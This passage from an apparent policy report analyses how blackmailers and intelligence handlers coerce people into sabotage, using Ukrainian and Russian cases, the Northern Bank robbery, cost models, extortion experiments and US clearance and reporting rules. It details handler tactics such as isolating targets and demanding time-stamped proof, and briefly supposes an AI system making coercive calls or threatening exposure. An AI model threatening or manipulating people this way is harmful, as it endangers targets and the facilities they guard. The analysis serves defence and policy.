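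In August 2025 the FSB said that Ukrainian intelligence had tricked five elderly women out of their savings and pressed them into preparing attacks on soldiers with disguised bombs that would have killed the women too. Meduza's *Russia says Ukrainian intelligence scammed elderly women* reports these claims as allegations. The FSB also said that someone posing as an investigator had told a 54-year-old woman about a loan for the Ukrainian military, got her to borrow more than three million roubles against her flat, and later sent her to the FSB's Crimean office with a hidden bomb. Defense Mirror's *Explosive Found in Sacred Icon in Alleged Plot against Russian FSB* and the state news agency TASS both repeat the FSB's account.

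Kyiv and Moscow both deny running such operations. Stevens thinks Ukrainian agents very likely ran or helped the campaign in Russia, but that nobody can confidently attribute any one attack to them. He also believes a phone scammer was directing the young man whose bomb killed two policemen and himself in Moscow on 24 December 2025. Reuters' *Two police officers killed by bomb in Moscow* (2025), written that day, mentions only a man acting suspiciously near the spot where a bomb had killed a general two days before. If Stevens is right, someone used the phone to manipulate a stranger into a deadly attack, but we still wouldn't know whether the bomber was threatened, deceived or both.

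### Prisoners' families

Russian agents can use the treatment of captured Ukrainian soldiers to blackmail their relatives. Svitlana, an army medic's wife, told the BBC in *'Your husband's being tortured, and it's your fault'* that a man called and offered better treatment for her husband if she burned a recruitment office, a military vehicle or a railway electrical box. She remembered the official advice to prisoners' families to stall, record everything and report it. The SBU told her to keep the man talking, so she pretended to agree.

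When she finally told him she had changed her mind, he said the Russians would kill her husband, and he kept calling for days to say they were torturing him. She could not tell whether he could carry out the threat. Her husband later came home and told her that his captors had never acted on the threat.

Callers demanded that Karina Remez blow up a communications tower and reveal military locations, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia blackmails the desperate families of Ukrainian POWs*. They put her husband on the phone, and in later calls she heard screams in the background. She asked for proof that the screams were his, refused to cooperate and told Ukrainian intelligence. A court in Russia later sentenced her husband to 18 years.

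Petro Yatsenko, a spokesman for Ukraine's prisoner-of-war headquarters, told the BBC that Russian agents contact about half of all prisoners' families. Russia is thought to hold more than 8,000 prisoners, so that would be at least 4,000 families. Even if each of the 1,100 Ukrainians accused of sabotage and similar crimes came from a different one of those families, little more than a quarter of the families would have given in. The real share is probably far lower, because most of the accused were working for money.

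That estimate leaves out relatives who passed on information and saboteurs who were never caught. Some families may also have received only an offer, with no threat. Still, the estimate is consistent with a Ukrainian intelligence source's statement to the BBC that few relatives cooperate, and it is the closest thing to a compliance rate for this war.

### Bank officials, passwords and William Wragg

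Criminals in other settings have forced people to misuse their jobs, usually with threats of violence. The Northern Bank robbery in Belfast shows how well this can work. On the evening of 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of two bank officials, Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan. They held Ward's family there and took McMullan's wife away. The next day the two officials went to work as normal at the bank's headquarters, and that evening they helped the gang remove about £26.5 million. Ward had first carried out a bag holding about £1 million, apparently as a test. Police learned of the robbery late that night, after the money had gone.

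Both officials did what the gang demanded, and because it controlled both, neither could act as a check on the other. But the gang needed armed men at two addresses, and the officials had to stay silent for only about a day. Even after the crime, it can be hard to tell a coerced insider from an accomplice. Prosecutors later accused Ward of helping willingly, and he was acquitted in 2008.

Hackers have made similar threats from a distance. In October 2023 Microsoft published a report on Octo Tempest, its name for a group of English-speaking criminals who break into companies and extort money from them. In rare cases, Microsoft said, the group phoned or texted employees, used their home addresses and relatives' names, and threatened physical harm unless they gave up their work passwords. Microsoft didn't say how often this succeeded. The demand suits a remote blackmailer because the employee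 can meet it in seconds, and the hackers can test the password at once and then do any technical work themselves.

The British MP William Wragg faced only the threat of exposure. In April 2024 he told The Times that he had sent intimate pictures to a man he met on the dating app Grindr. The man then asked for other people's phone numbers, and Wragg handed some over because he was frightened that the man had compromising material on him. Several people in Westminster had received flirtatious messages from a stranger. Wragg admitted what he had done after the press had begun reporting on the messages. He apologised and gave up his committee posts, and then his party's whip.

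Wragg was an experienced politician who chaired a parliamentary committee, so youth and poverty don't explain why he gave in. The request was small and he could meet it from his own phone, yet he said he had given only some of the numbers. Nobody knows what he would have done if the man had asked for something dangerous.

### Why some threats worked

Handlers look for people who have nobody to ask for help. The SBU agent in Vika's case said that teenagers are easier to work with because they aren't psychologically ready for such pressure. The FSB's advice, reported by The Moscow Times (2025), singles out elderly people who live alone. Prisoners' wives faced far worse threats than most of these targets, but they had official instructions and someone to call. Isolation probably matters more than age. Vika had a boyfriend and a brother who cared about her, but told neither of them what she was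 carrying.

Constant instruction keeps a target isolated during the act. Ivanova was on the phone with her false officer, Vika was on the phone with Danylo, and The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* describes handlers who watched young couriers over live video. Someone taking orders every few minutes has little chance to reconsider. Stevens expects AI to reduce the number of fluent speakers needed for such calls, and an AI system could presumably make 155 calls without getting tired. But the target has to be able to answer, and many control rooms and weapons sites restrict personal phones.

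The acts were also quick and crude. An untrained boy can set fire to a railway cabinet in a few minutes, and he doesn't need authorized access. Mistakes are still common. In Odesa, a 17-year-old who had agreed to burn a military vehicle for about $200 instead destroyed a civilian's family car that was painted in camouflage.

Threats of violence don't always work where threats of exposure fail. The Northern Bank officials and D obeyed threats against their families, but Remez and Svitlana refused. The difference may be whether obeying seemed likely to save anyone. The bank officials knew that armed men had their relatives and wanted one night's work. Prisoners' families were dealing with a caller who could make the same demand every week, and Yatsenko warns them that Russia has no reason to exchange a prisoner whose family is useful.

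Threatening exposure has a similar problem, because the blackmailer can keep the photos forever. A threat to publish them is also less serious than a threat to kill a husband, although it may not have felt that way to a 14-year-old. An AI system could threaten exposure remotely without help, but it would need people at the scene to do what the Belfast gang did.

Handlers can check remote sabotage only through evidence that the saboteur supplies. Svitlana's caller wanted a photograph with the date in it. A recruiter in the Chernihiv region demanded video stamped with the time and place before he would pay a group of boys for burning railway signalling equipment. According to prosecutors, the boys lit the fire, filmed it, put it out with water they had brought, and sent him the clip. The flames were real, but the video gave him a poor idea of the damage. Some of the boys were later caught trying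 to set another fire, and quickly confessed and named everyone in the group.

### Has anyone blackmailed an operator into sabotage?

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which blackmail made a worker at a power company, railway, waterworks, nuclear site or weapons unit commit sabotage. The people who burned railway equipment in Ukraine and the girl in Ternopil were all outsiders.

The closest attempts to blackmail people into sabotage involved soldiers. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, Russian forces seized Ukrainian servicemen's wives and fathers in occupied areas early in the full-scale invasion. They then called the servicemen from their relatives' phones and threatened to torture or kill the relatives unless the servicemen committed sabotage or gave information about their units. Taking a relative hostage gives far more leverage than having a compromising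 picture.

Serhiy Shalaiev, a Ukrainian soldier who had been absent without leave for several weeks, shot and killed the nationalist activist Demyan Hanul in Odesa in March 2025 and pleaded guilty to the murder. Prosecutors believe he acted for a caller who posed as an SBU officer and offered him a job with the agency. If so, the caller persuaded him with a lie and the promise of a reward, without blackmail.

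Perhaps few blackmailers have tried to force operators to commit sabotage. A recruiter can pay a teenager a few hundred dollars or less to burn a railway cabinet beside the track. He needs an operator only for equipment that outsiders can't reach, and the operator would still have to get past colleagues, alarms and a security office. There may also have been attempts that operators refused and employers kept quiet. Successful sabotage could stay hidden too, because an operator who shut the wrong valve under threat might let the company blame human error.

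## When does giving in cost less than confessing?

William Wragg gave a blackmailer some phone numbers, while Joseph Alsop gave the KGB nothing. One way to explain such different responses is to compare the harm each man expected from giving in with the harm he expected from confessing. A simple model of this choice leaves out a lot, but it shows which harms matter most and why a demand for sabotage is so different from a demand for money.

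### The costs of refusing, complying and reporting

Let E be the harm from exposure, which covers whatever the target fears losing, such as a marriage, a job or the respect of friends. If the target refuses and tells no one, the blackmailer releases the material with probability q, so the expected harm is qE.

A target who complies bears the cost of the act itself, A, such as a payment or the risk of prison. The blackmailer still has the material, so some chance of exposure, r, remains. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, warns that sextortionists may release images even after the victim pays. Complying therefore costs A + rE.

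A target who reports the threat faces a sanction, S, such as a reprimand or a suspended clearance. Exposure may still follow, but its probability, q′, is probably lower if investigators or online platforms help. The harm from exposure, E′, is also smaller because some of the people whose reaction the target feared already know. The expected harm from reporting is therefore S + q′E′.

As an invented example, suppose E is 100, q is 0.5, r is 0.3, S is 35, q′ is 0.4 and E′ is 50, and the blackmailer wants a payment that costs the target 2.

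| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and tell no one | 0.5 × 100 | 50 |
| Pay once | 2 + 0.3 × 100 | 32 |
| Report | 35 + 0.4 × 50 | 55 |

To a target, paying once looks like the best option and reporting the worst. This view isn't foolish, even though investigators advise people not to pay.

Complying is better than refusing only if A is less than (q − r)E, which is 20 here. The blackmailer's leverage therefore depends on both how damaging the secret is and how much complying reduces the chance of exposure. If the target thinks the blackmailer will publish whatever happens, or never will, q and r are equal and even a small payment gains nothing. If q is 0.08, roughly the share of online strangers who carried out their threats in Thorn's survey, payment is worth at most 8, even if it removes the risk completely.

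A worse secret can make reporting a better choice than paying. If E rises while E′ stays at half of E and S stays at 35, the target does better by reporting than by making a single payment once E passes 330. But a worse secret usually brings a heavier sanction too, so this may apply to few targets.

### When the demand is sabotage

Suppose the blackmailer wants an operator to disable a safety system, and the punishment for doing so is 1,000, ten times as bad as exposure. If the operator thinks the chance of being caught is p, the expected harm from complying is 1,000p + 30. That is less than the 50 from refusing only if p is below 2 percent. An operator would have trouble believing the chance is that low when only a dozen people have access to the equipment.

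The operator could also pretend to comply. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that people often can't observe whether someone has kept a bargain, so they may have to tie it to something they can see. Someone who buys votes in a secret ballot, for example, may pay only if the candidate wins. A blackmailer outside a plant has the same trouble checking what the operator does inside. If pretending carries a 40 percent chance of exposure and almost no other cost, its expected cost is 40, which is lower than the cost of refusing and far lower than that of sabotage with a serious risk of arrest.

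Schelling also noticed that people who can't do what a blackmailer wants are safer from threats. He gave the example of watchmen and policemen, who are harder to bribe or threaten when they are rotated or assigned in random pairs. The two-person rule can have the same effect. It raises an operator's chance of being caught and gives a blackmailer less reason to choose that operator.

The sanction for reporting matters even more. If S falls from 35 to 5, a target who reports loses 25. A target who complies loses at least 30 from the remaining risk of exposure, even if the act adds nothing to that loss. The target then has no reason to do anything the blackmailer asks, however small. In this example any S below 10 is enough, and an employer's rules largely determine S.

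### Why a blackmailer can't easily promise to stop

Paying costs 32 if the blackmailer doesn't come back. If he does, and each further payment adds 2, ten payments in total cost 50, the same as refusing. Paying is worse than refusing if there are more than ten payments, and worse than reporting if there are more than twelve. *Sexual extortion trends and challenges*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns that repeat demands are likely.

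A target who considers each demand separately may never notice the total. At the eleventh demand, the first ten payments can't be recovered, and the choice is again between 32 for paying and 50 for refusing. Paying looks reasonable each time, but a target who had foreseen all eleven demands would have refused the first.

The blackmailer might collect more from cautious targets if he could make a binding promise to stop after one payment, but such a promise is very hard to make. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears he will go to the police. The prisoner wants to promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise believable. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail, or to commit such an act while the kidnapper watches. The kidnapper then has a hold over the prisoner and can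 let him go.

Blackmail victims would need a similar hold over the blackmailer. In principle they have one, because they can report the crime. But the threat of reporting is weak if a sailor knows only the blackmailer's false name and Skype account. It is stronger against a colleague or former partner, whom the police can find.

*Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki, 2025) models blackmail in which the blackmailer can't commit to not coming back for more. Blackmail can still succeed under some conditions, but the victim has to pay a premium that makes silence worth more to the blackmailer than taking the money and revealing the secret anyway. So a very small payment may not buy much safety. The economists Choi and Thum study corrupt officials, who can also demand another bribe after receiving one. In their model, an official's future demands are partly random, so someone who pays can't predict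 whether the official will return.

### Why carrying out the threat wastes it

Some threats are believable because the person making them would want to carry them out anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats that would hurt both sides if carried out. Once such a threat has failed, the threatener has no reason to carry it out except that he has committed himself to doing so. A blackmailer is often in a similar position. If the target refuses, sending the video to the target's mother brings in no money, gives the police more evidence, and means he can no longer use that threat.

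In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) model a threatener who can't commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to holding back if the victim pays. They assume that he can carry out the threat only once, which fits a secret well. If carrying it out would leave him worse off, he can't extract any money, because he would have no reason to follow through.

If the threatener would benefit from carrying out the threat, perhaps because he enjoys revenge, the outcome depends on whether the number of rounds is fixed. If it is, he would release the material after the last round whatever he had received, so the victim has no reason to make the final payment. In the round before that, the threatener therefore has no further payment to wait for, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the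 threat. If there is no fixed end, the victim can keep paying, and the threatener stays silent because he expects the next payment.

In that last case, the repeated demands that make paying expensive also keep the secret safe. This suits an intelligence service that wants documents every month, but not someone who wants one act of sabotage. Once the operator has disabled the alarm, the blackmailer expects nothing more from him and has less reason to stay silent. An operator who realises this will expect compliance to make little difference to the chance of exposure. (The blackmailer might still keep quiet to avoid leading investigators to himself.)

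Scammers collect a lot of money even though releasing a video usually gains them nothing. Targets can't be sure the threat is a bluff, because they can't tell how much the blackmailer would lose by releasing the video and some blackmailers do follow through. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture on diplomacy, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the person making it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he would forfeit by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. An anonymous scammer can most easily use the last two.

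A gang can also make its threats credible by preparing to carry them out. *Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997) models a gang that invests in advance in its ability to retaliate, while potential victims don't know how much it has invested. When there are few potential victims, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody gains by changing course alone) has no extortion, but when there are many, every equilibrium involves extortion and some actual violence.

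The Philippine offices resembled a gang with many victims, because they could spread the cost of staff and training over hundreds of targets. A blackmailer who wants one particular operator is closer to a gang with few victims. But the comparison is loose, since sending a file is much easier than hurting someone, and a state may be willing to spend a lot on one target.

Someone who threatens many targets may also carry out a threat to convince later targets that he is serious. Dal Bó models a corrupt judge who builds a reputation by giving unfairly harsh sentences to defendants who don't pay bribes. Sextortionists would find it harder to build such a reputation, because their victims seldom know what happened to anyone else.

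A blackmailer can carry out a threat in stages to avoid using up all his material at once. Schelling observed that a series of small threats can be more believable than one large one, since the threatener can carry out the first few to show that he means the rest. Someone with a video and a list of 200 contacts could send one picture to one cousin and then wait. He would show that he was serious and keep most of his leverage, although the cousin might persuade the target to go to the police. Staging the threat works less well when the material is a single fact that one listener can pass on to everyone.

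### After the first illegal act

If the target gives in and hands over a restricted document, the blackmailer can then reveal a crime as well as an affair. In invented figures again, E rises from 100 to 600 and S from 35 to 300, while q and r stay the same. The target now loses 300 by refusing. Reporting brings a loss of 320, including the same 20 as before for the risk that the original material still gets out. Complying again brings a loss of 180, plus the loss from the next act.

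Before handing over the document, the target would commit sabotage only if the chance of being caught was below 2 percent. The limit is now 12 percent because the alternatives have become much worse, not because the target has become braver or less loyal. An employer's promise not to punish people for affairs wouldn't help much, because the target now has a more serious offence to admit.

Handing over the document gives the blackmailer more material to use against the target, just as Schelling's prisoner gives his kidnapper such material by committing a crime in front of him, but the target may not realize this at the time.

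The blackmailer also has more to lose. Exposing Vassall as a spy would have ended the KGB's supply of secrets from him and drawn attention to the officers who ran him. A target who understood this would lower his estimate of q, but a frightened person may not want to risk prison on that estimate.

### An experiment with extortionate computer strategies

In these models, people give in whenever doing so leaves them better off than any other option. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested in a laboratory whether people actually do this. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds of a game against a computer program. The researchers didn't tell them how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program.

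In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate. Each earned €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned €0.50.

Some students played against a generous program, and others against one of two extortionate ones. The more extortionate one cooperated only if the student had cooperated in the round before, and then only 54 or 69 percent of the time, depending on its own last move. Based on the published probabilities, a student who always cooperated with it would earn about 19 cents a round in the long run, while the program would earn about 37. A student who never cooperated would earn only 10 cents. So students could make the most money by accepting the unfair treatment.

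Many students didn't give in. Students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7 percent against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous one. Students who played against the strongest extortioner earned an average of a little under 13 cents a round, well below the roughly 19 cents they could have earned.

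The extortionate programs beat their human opponents but averaged only 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, while the generous ones averaged 23.5 and 23.7. When a student cooperated 10 percent less often with the strongest extortioner, the program lost about 2.9 cents a round and the student lost about 1.1. Hilbe and colleagues think the students were willing to lose money to punish unfairness, and more than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Students cooperated much more with the generous programs, which were just as complicated, so failure to learn the best response in time probably isn't the whole explanation, though it may have affected some students.

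Unlike blackmail victims, the students in the game had no secret to protect and faced no explicit demand or threat. They could lose only a few cents and could hurt their opponent by withholding cooperation, whereas a sailor who refuses to pay denies a scammer $500 and risks much more himself. Anonymity protected the students from shame, and they had no supervisor to tell. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people sometimes accept a loss to resist exploitation, but it is not evidence of how many would refuse a blackmailer.

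Later experiments suggest that the balance of power matters. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player could have the other replaced. Powerful players who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents a round, while their partners earned 16.1. Powerful players who didn't extort earned 22.1. A blackmailer also has more power than the target, so this setup is probably a better comparison. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people who tried to extort each other succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

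Resisting an extortioner may not change their behavior. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones because their partners gave up some of their own earnings to fight back. A €10 bonus still made extortion profitable, and the extortioners didn't become more cooperative as the game went on.

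### Panic, shame, loyalty and mistakes

Panic can distort a target's estimates. *How sextortion scammers get nude images of victims*, in the Kyabram Free Press, quotes a scammer who wrote, "Even if you block me I will still spread this." A target who believes that will think q is close to 1.

But panic seems to do more than raise the estimates of harm and risk. If the target in the first example thought exposure would cost 1,000, and E′ were still half of that, reporting would cost 235 and one payment 302. Someone who merely overestimated the harm should therefore report. Yet many frightened people pay, probably because payment promises immediate relief. The model also leaves out self-harm, and someone considering it isn't calmly comparing these costs.

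People can reconsider once the first fear has passed. *Breaking the silence*, a study of 175 victims' posts on Reddit, describes coping as a process in which victims assess the threat, respond and later reassess it. A target who pays in the first hour may well report the next morning. A scammer already has the money by then, but the report could ruin a plan for sabotage.

Shame makes reporting hard even when the employer is lenient. Suppose 10 of the 35 points in S come from official punishment and 25 from having to tell a supervisor about the pictures. If the employer drops the punishment, reporting still totals 45 points, so paying once, at 32, still looks better. A supervisor who reacts kindly can reduce the other 25, but the target has to guess how the supervisor will react.

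Loyalty can make sabotage unacceptable even to someone who expects to get away with it. An operator who counts betraying colleagues as a loss of 50 has no reason to comply, however small the risk of being caught, because compliance reduces the expected harm from exposure by only 20. Loyalty can also help the blackmailer. Scarbeck passed on secrets partly to protect the woman he loved, and a service member might keep quiet about a video to protect someone else who appears in it.

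Mistaken beliefs can change any of these costs. The South Carolina prisoners raised E by persuading men that they had exchanged pictures with a child, and S by threatening them with a dishonourable discharge. The Kharkiv girl who thought she was planting a listening device didn't know how serious A was. A target who believes the chance of being caught is 1 percent when it is really 30 may agree to something that a better-informed person would refuse.

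Targets can also misjudge how their employers would respond. If a security office would respond to a report with a sanction of 5, but the target expects 35, the target will still prefer to pay. The employer needs to explain its policy before anyone receives a threat, because someone facing a deadline may not stop to look it up.

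## Do clearance and reporting rules weaken blackmail?

Employers partly determine what a blackmail target has to fear. If a sailor would lose his security clearance over an affair, anyone who learns of it can threaten his job as well as his marriage. If his security office is lenient with people who come forward, he can report the threat and keep his job, though the blackmailer can still threaten his marriage.

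Employers have a good reason to care about private secrets. Someone hiding an affair is easier to pressure, so the people who grant clearances want to know about it. But treating the secrets they find more harshly gives people more reason to hide them.

### What confessing does to a clearance

The main American rules are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy for the whole government. Adjudicators decide whether someone may hold a clearance by weighing each case under 13 guidelines.

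Guidelines D and E matter most for sextortion. Guideline D concerns sexual behaviour, including behaviour over video or in writing, so a webcam recording counts. Even legal behaviour can be disqualifying if it leaves the person open to coercion. Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers any other conduct that leaves someone open to coercion, including activities that could damage their "personal, professional, or community standing" if people knew about them. That wording is partly circular, because an affair damages someone's professional standing only if the employer minds.

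Both guidelines also list what counts in a person's favour. Under Guideline D, it helps if nobody can still use the behaviour for coercion. Under Guideline E, it helps if the person has taken steps to reduce the vulnerability, or corrected a lie promptly and before anyone brought it up. When the person already has a clearance, adjudicators should also consider whether he volunteered the information, told the truth and sought help. Under a separate guideline on foreign influence, promptly reporting threats from abroad counts in the person's favour.

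A sailor who reports a webcam threat to his security officer the next morning therefore has a decent case for keeping his clearance. But if his wife still doesn't know about the video, the blackmailer can threaten to send it to her, and an adjudicator might reasonably worry about that. Removing the vulnerability completely could mean telling her too, and some people would rather lose their clearance than do that.

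The sailor also has no guarantee of keeping his clearance. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and they have to consider suspending his clearance while they decide. A frightened person can't easily predict how his own case would go. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which rules on contractors' clearances, refused one in a 2025 decision that involved sexual behaviour, personal conduct, foreign influence and misuse of computers. It granted one in a case that began in 2022 and involved only sexual behaviour and personal conduct.

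Hiding a relationship at first makes it harder to report later. Someone who left a foreign girlfriend off a security form has to confess to the lie as well as the relationship, and a blackmailer who knows she was left off can threaten to reveal both. Punishing lies harshly encourages people to be honest at the start, but it also gives anyone who has already lied a reason to keep lying.

People who have given in to a blackmailer still have some protection, depending on what they did. If they broke the law, the Security Executive Agent tells adjudicators to count the coercion in their favour, provided the pressure has ended. Victims who went into debt to pay could argue that the cause was largely beyond their control, a defence that explicitly covers identity theft. But the guideline on handling protected information makes no allowance for coercion. Someone who handed over a classified document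 under threat would have to argue that the circumstances were so unusual that it won't happen again. The rules are therefore most forgiving before a victim hands over any documents, which is also when Vassall could most easily have gone to his superiors.

### Which threats people have to report

SEAD 4's companion directive, the Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), or SEAD 3, requires people who hold clearances or sensitive government positions to report any attempt to use blackmail or coercion to get classified or other legally protected information from them. The report should include the date, the method of contact, any electronic address and the type of information the blackmailer wanted. Those who don't report can lose their clearance.

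Read literally, the blackmail clause doesn't cover demands for money or for an act such as switching off an alarm. Other clauses partly fill this gap by requiring clearance holders to report contact with suspected foreign intelligence services and any exchange of personal information with a foreigner. But a man who thinks he has been flirting with a woman in Ohio won't know that either requirement applies.

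The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most American clearances, asks for more than SEAD 3 does. Its *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat* lists a personal concern that someone is trying to exploit you among the things to self-report. This is easier to apply than the SEAD 3 clause because the target doesn't have to work out who the blackmailer is or what he will want next.

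Colleagues must also report each other for things like crime, heavy debts and apparent mental health problems that might affect their ability to protect secrets. The U.S. Army's *SEAD 3 reporting requirements aid security, counterintelligence efforts* warns that someone who conceals what they know about a coworker may put their own clearance at risk. This duty makes a coerced insider more likely to be noticed, but it also makes it riskier to confide in a friend at work, who may have to report the conversation.

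Military personnel have a further duty under the Department of Defense's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011). They must report suspected foreign intelligence threats to a counterintelligence office or, if none is available, to their security officer, supervisor or commander without delay. The list of things to report includes attempts to lure personnel into compromising positions. Staying silent can lead to punishment under military law. (The Department of Defense issued a revised version of the directive in 2020.)

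The 72-hour deadline in NCIS guidance comes from this directive. It applies to whoever receives the report, so a supervisor has 72 hours to forward it to counterintelligence officers. If no foreign service seems to be involved, those officers must pass it to law enforcement or command authorities, so a sailor can't count on keeping a sextortion case from his commander. A blackmailer may also demand an answer the same day, so the first person the sailor tells has to help him without waiting for the specialists.

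The 2025 refusal still relied on the 2017 version of SEAD 4, but the government has been changing how it monitors clearance holders. Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that DCSA ended periodic reinvestigations of contractors in May 2026. Contractors now update a questionnaire every five years, while automated checks search official and commercial records for problems. These checks can find an arrest or a bankruptcy but are unlikely to find a video on a scammer's phone, so the agency still depends on people to report sextortion.

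It may be hard to tell how well the new system works. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026), Congress's auditors found that more than 60 percent of the selected data used to oversee clearances in fiscal 2024 wasn't reliable enough.

### Missile crews and reactor operators

In the American military's personnel reliability program, a certifying official, usually a commander, reviews people's medical and personnel records before deciding who may work with nuclear weapons. Members must then report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's.

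Suppose a missile officer reports that someone is threatening to release a video of her. The certifying official can immediately suspend her from nuclear duties, consult medical staff, and then return her to work or remove her permanently. The suspension ends any sabotage plan that depends on her, whether or not she would have gone through with it.

A temporary suspension may feel like a punishment to an officer whose crewmates are covering her shifts and wondering why, even though officially it isn't one. If the blackmailer warned her that her commander would take her off the job, his warning has come true, which makes his other threats more believable.

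A duty to report doesn't ensure that people do it, even in this heavily screened group. In 2014, Air Force investigators conducting a drug inquiry discovered by accident that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James blamed a climate of fear in which officers felt they needed perfect scores, although 90 percent was enough to pass. The case involved test cheating rather than intimate pictures, but it suggests that reliability programs don't necessarily make people candid.

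Civilian nuclear plants work under rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Before letting someone into protected areas without an escort, the plant checks their identity, work history, credit and criminal record and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and coworkers then watch for worrying behaviour. Workers must promptly report arrests, charges and similar legal trouble, but that duty doesn't mention blackmail, so an operator who has broken no law could receive a threat without having to report it under that rule. (People with NRC security clearances have wider duties, which NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* describes.)

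A plant can withdraw an operator's access if it no longer considers him trustworthy and reliable. He can ask for a review, but plants share this information, so losing access at one makes it hard to find work at another. The rules also require plants to offer employees a confidential assistance program. Its counsellors must warn management if someone's condition poses an immediate hazard, but otherwise a frightened operator can talk to them instead of his supervisor without starting an access review.

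### Does fear of removal keep people from seeking help?

The best evidence concerns health care. In 2004 the psychiatrist Charles Hoge and colleagues published a survey of American soldiers and Marines around the time of their deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan. Among those who showed signs of a mental disorder, about half thought that seeking help would harm their careers, and even more expected their leaders to treat them differently. Only 23 to 40 percent had recently sought care. Some also had other reasons for not seeking it, such as trouble getting time off or distrust of mental health professionals.

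Pilots are a closer match for operators because they can lose their medical certificate, and therefore their work, over a health problem. In a 2022 study, William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots and found that 56 percent had avoided health care in some way because they feared losing their certificate. About 27 percent had withheld or misrepresented something on a health questionnaire. Pilots who disliked the system were probably more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower, but trained professionals still admitted hiding problems from the people responsible for safety.

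Clearance holders may overestimate the risk that seeking mental health care poses to their clearance. Pentagon figures show that it almost never withdraws a clearance over mental health alone, and SEAD 4 forbids adjudicators to hold counselling by itself against anyone. Under Army guidance, seeking care may even count in a person's favour. But suicidal behaviour and any stay in a psychiatric hospital can count against a clearance holder, which matters because some people threatened with exposure harm themselves. The rules include mitigating conditions, but someone in that state is unlikely to read them carefully before deciding whether to go to hospital.

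Neither survey included questions about blackmail. A pilot with chest pains can put off seeing a doctor for a month, but a blackmail target may have to decide what to do within hours, while someone threatens to expose him. That pressure might make him more willing to confess, or he might pay to keep his job safe for another day.

### The exclusion of gay employees

For decades the American government dismissed gay employees to guard against blackmail. In 1950 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Clyde Hoey concluded that gay people were unsuitable for government work and that foreign spies could easily blackmail them. Its investigation relied on the story of Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian officer. According to the historian David K. Johnson, the subcommittee could not find a single gay American who had been blackmailed into betraying state secrets.

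President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of 1953 made "sexual perversion" a reason to doubt that someone was fit for federal employment. Over the following years, thousands of people lost their jobs or resigned. In 1957, a Navy board under Captain S. H. Crittenden reported that there was no adequate data to support the idea that gay people were security risks, but the report stayed out of public view for almost two decades.

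The security services had a better argument than the Redl story. The KGB did look for gay men, as Vassall and Alsop both discovered, and would have kept doing so whatever the American government's hiring policy. An agency that stopped dismissing gay men would have removed only one of the things a blackmailer could threaten, because they also faced prison in many places and rejection by their families almost everywhere. It also couldn't be sure that a man who claimed to be open about his life really was. The agency lost little by turning away a good clerk, but another Vassall could give away secrets for years. And a lack of known cases might mean that the exclusion was working.

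A federal appeals court accepted part of this reasoning in 1990, in a case brought by a group called High Tech Gays. The court allowed the Pentagon to investigate gay applicants more thoroughly because hostile intelligence services targeted them, and considered it irrelevant whether those services acted on prejudice.

This argument supports checking people carefully, but it does little to justify dismissing all of them. The ban was easiest to enforce against people who were open about being gay, and they were the hardest to blackmail over it. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service dismissed in 1957, spent years making this point on behalf of people fighting for their clearances. Employees who successfully hid that they were gay kept their jobs, but the ban gave blackmailers leverage over them, because anyone who found out could end their careers.

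In a 1991 report for PERSEREC, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin counted 117 Americans known to have spied or tried to since 1945. Six were gay, and their usual motives were money and resentment. This is weak evidence of how vulnerable gay employees were, because the government had kept many gay people out of jobs where they could have spied. But it left the government with little basis for claiming that gay employees were unusually dangerous. Sarbin and Kenneth Karols had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier PERSEREC report, which the Pentagon rejected.

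In 1995 President Clinton barred the government from denying or revoking access to classified information solely because of a person's sexual orientation. The guidelines issued under that order, which FindLaw reproduces, prohibit adjudicators from treating orientation as disqualifying, and SEAD 4 has a similar rule.

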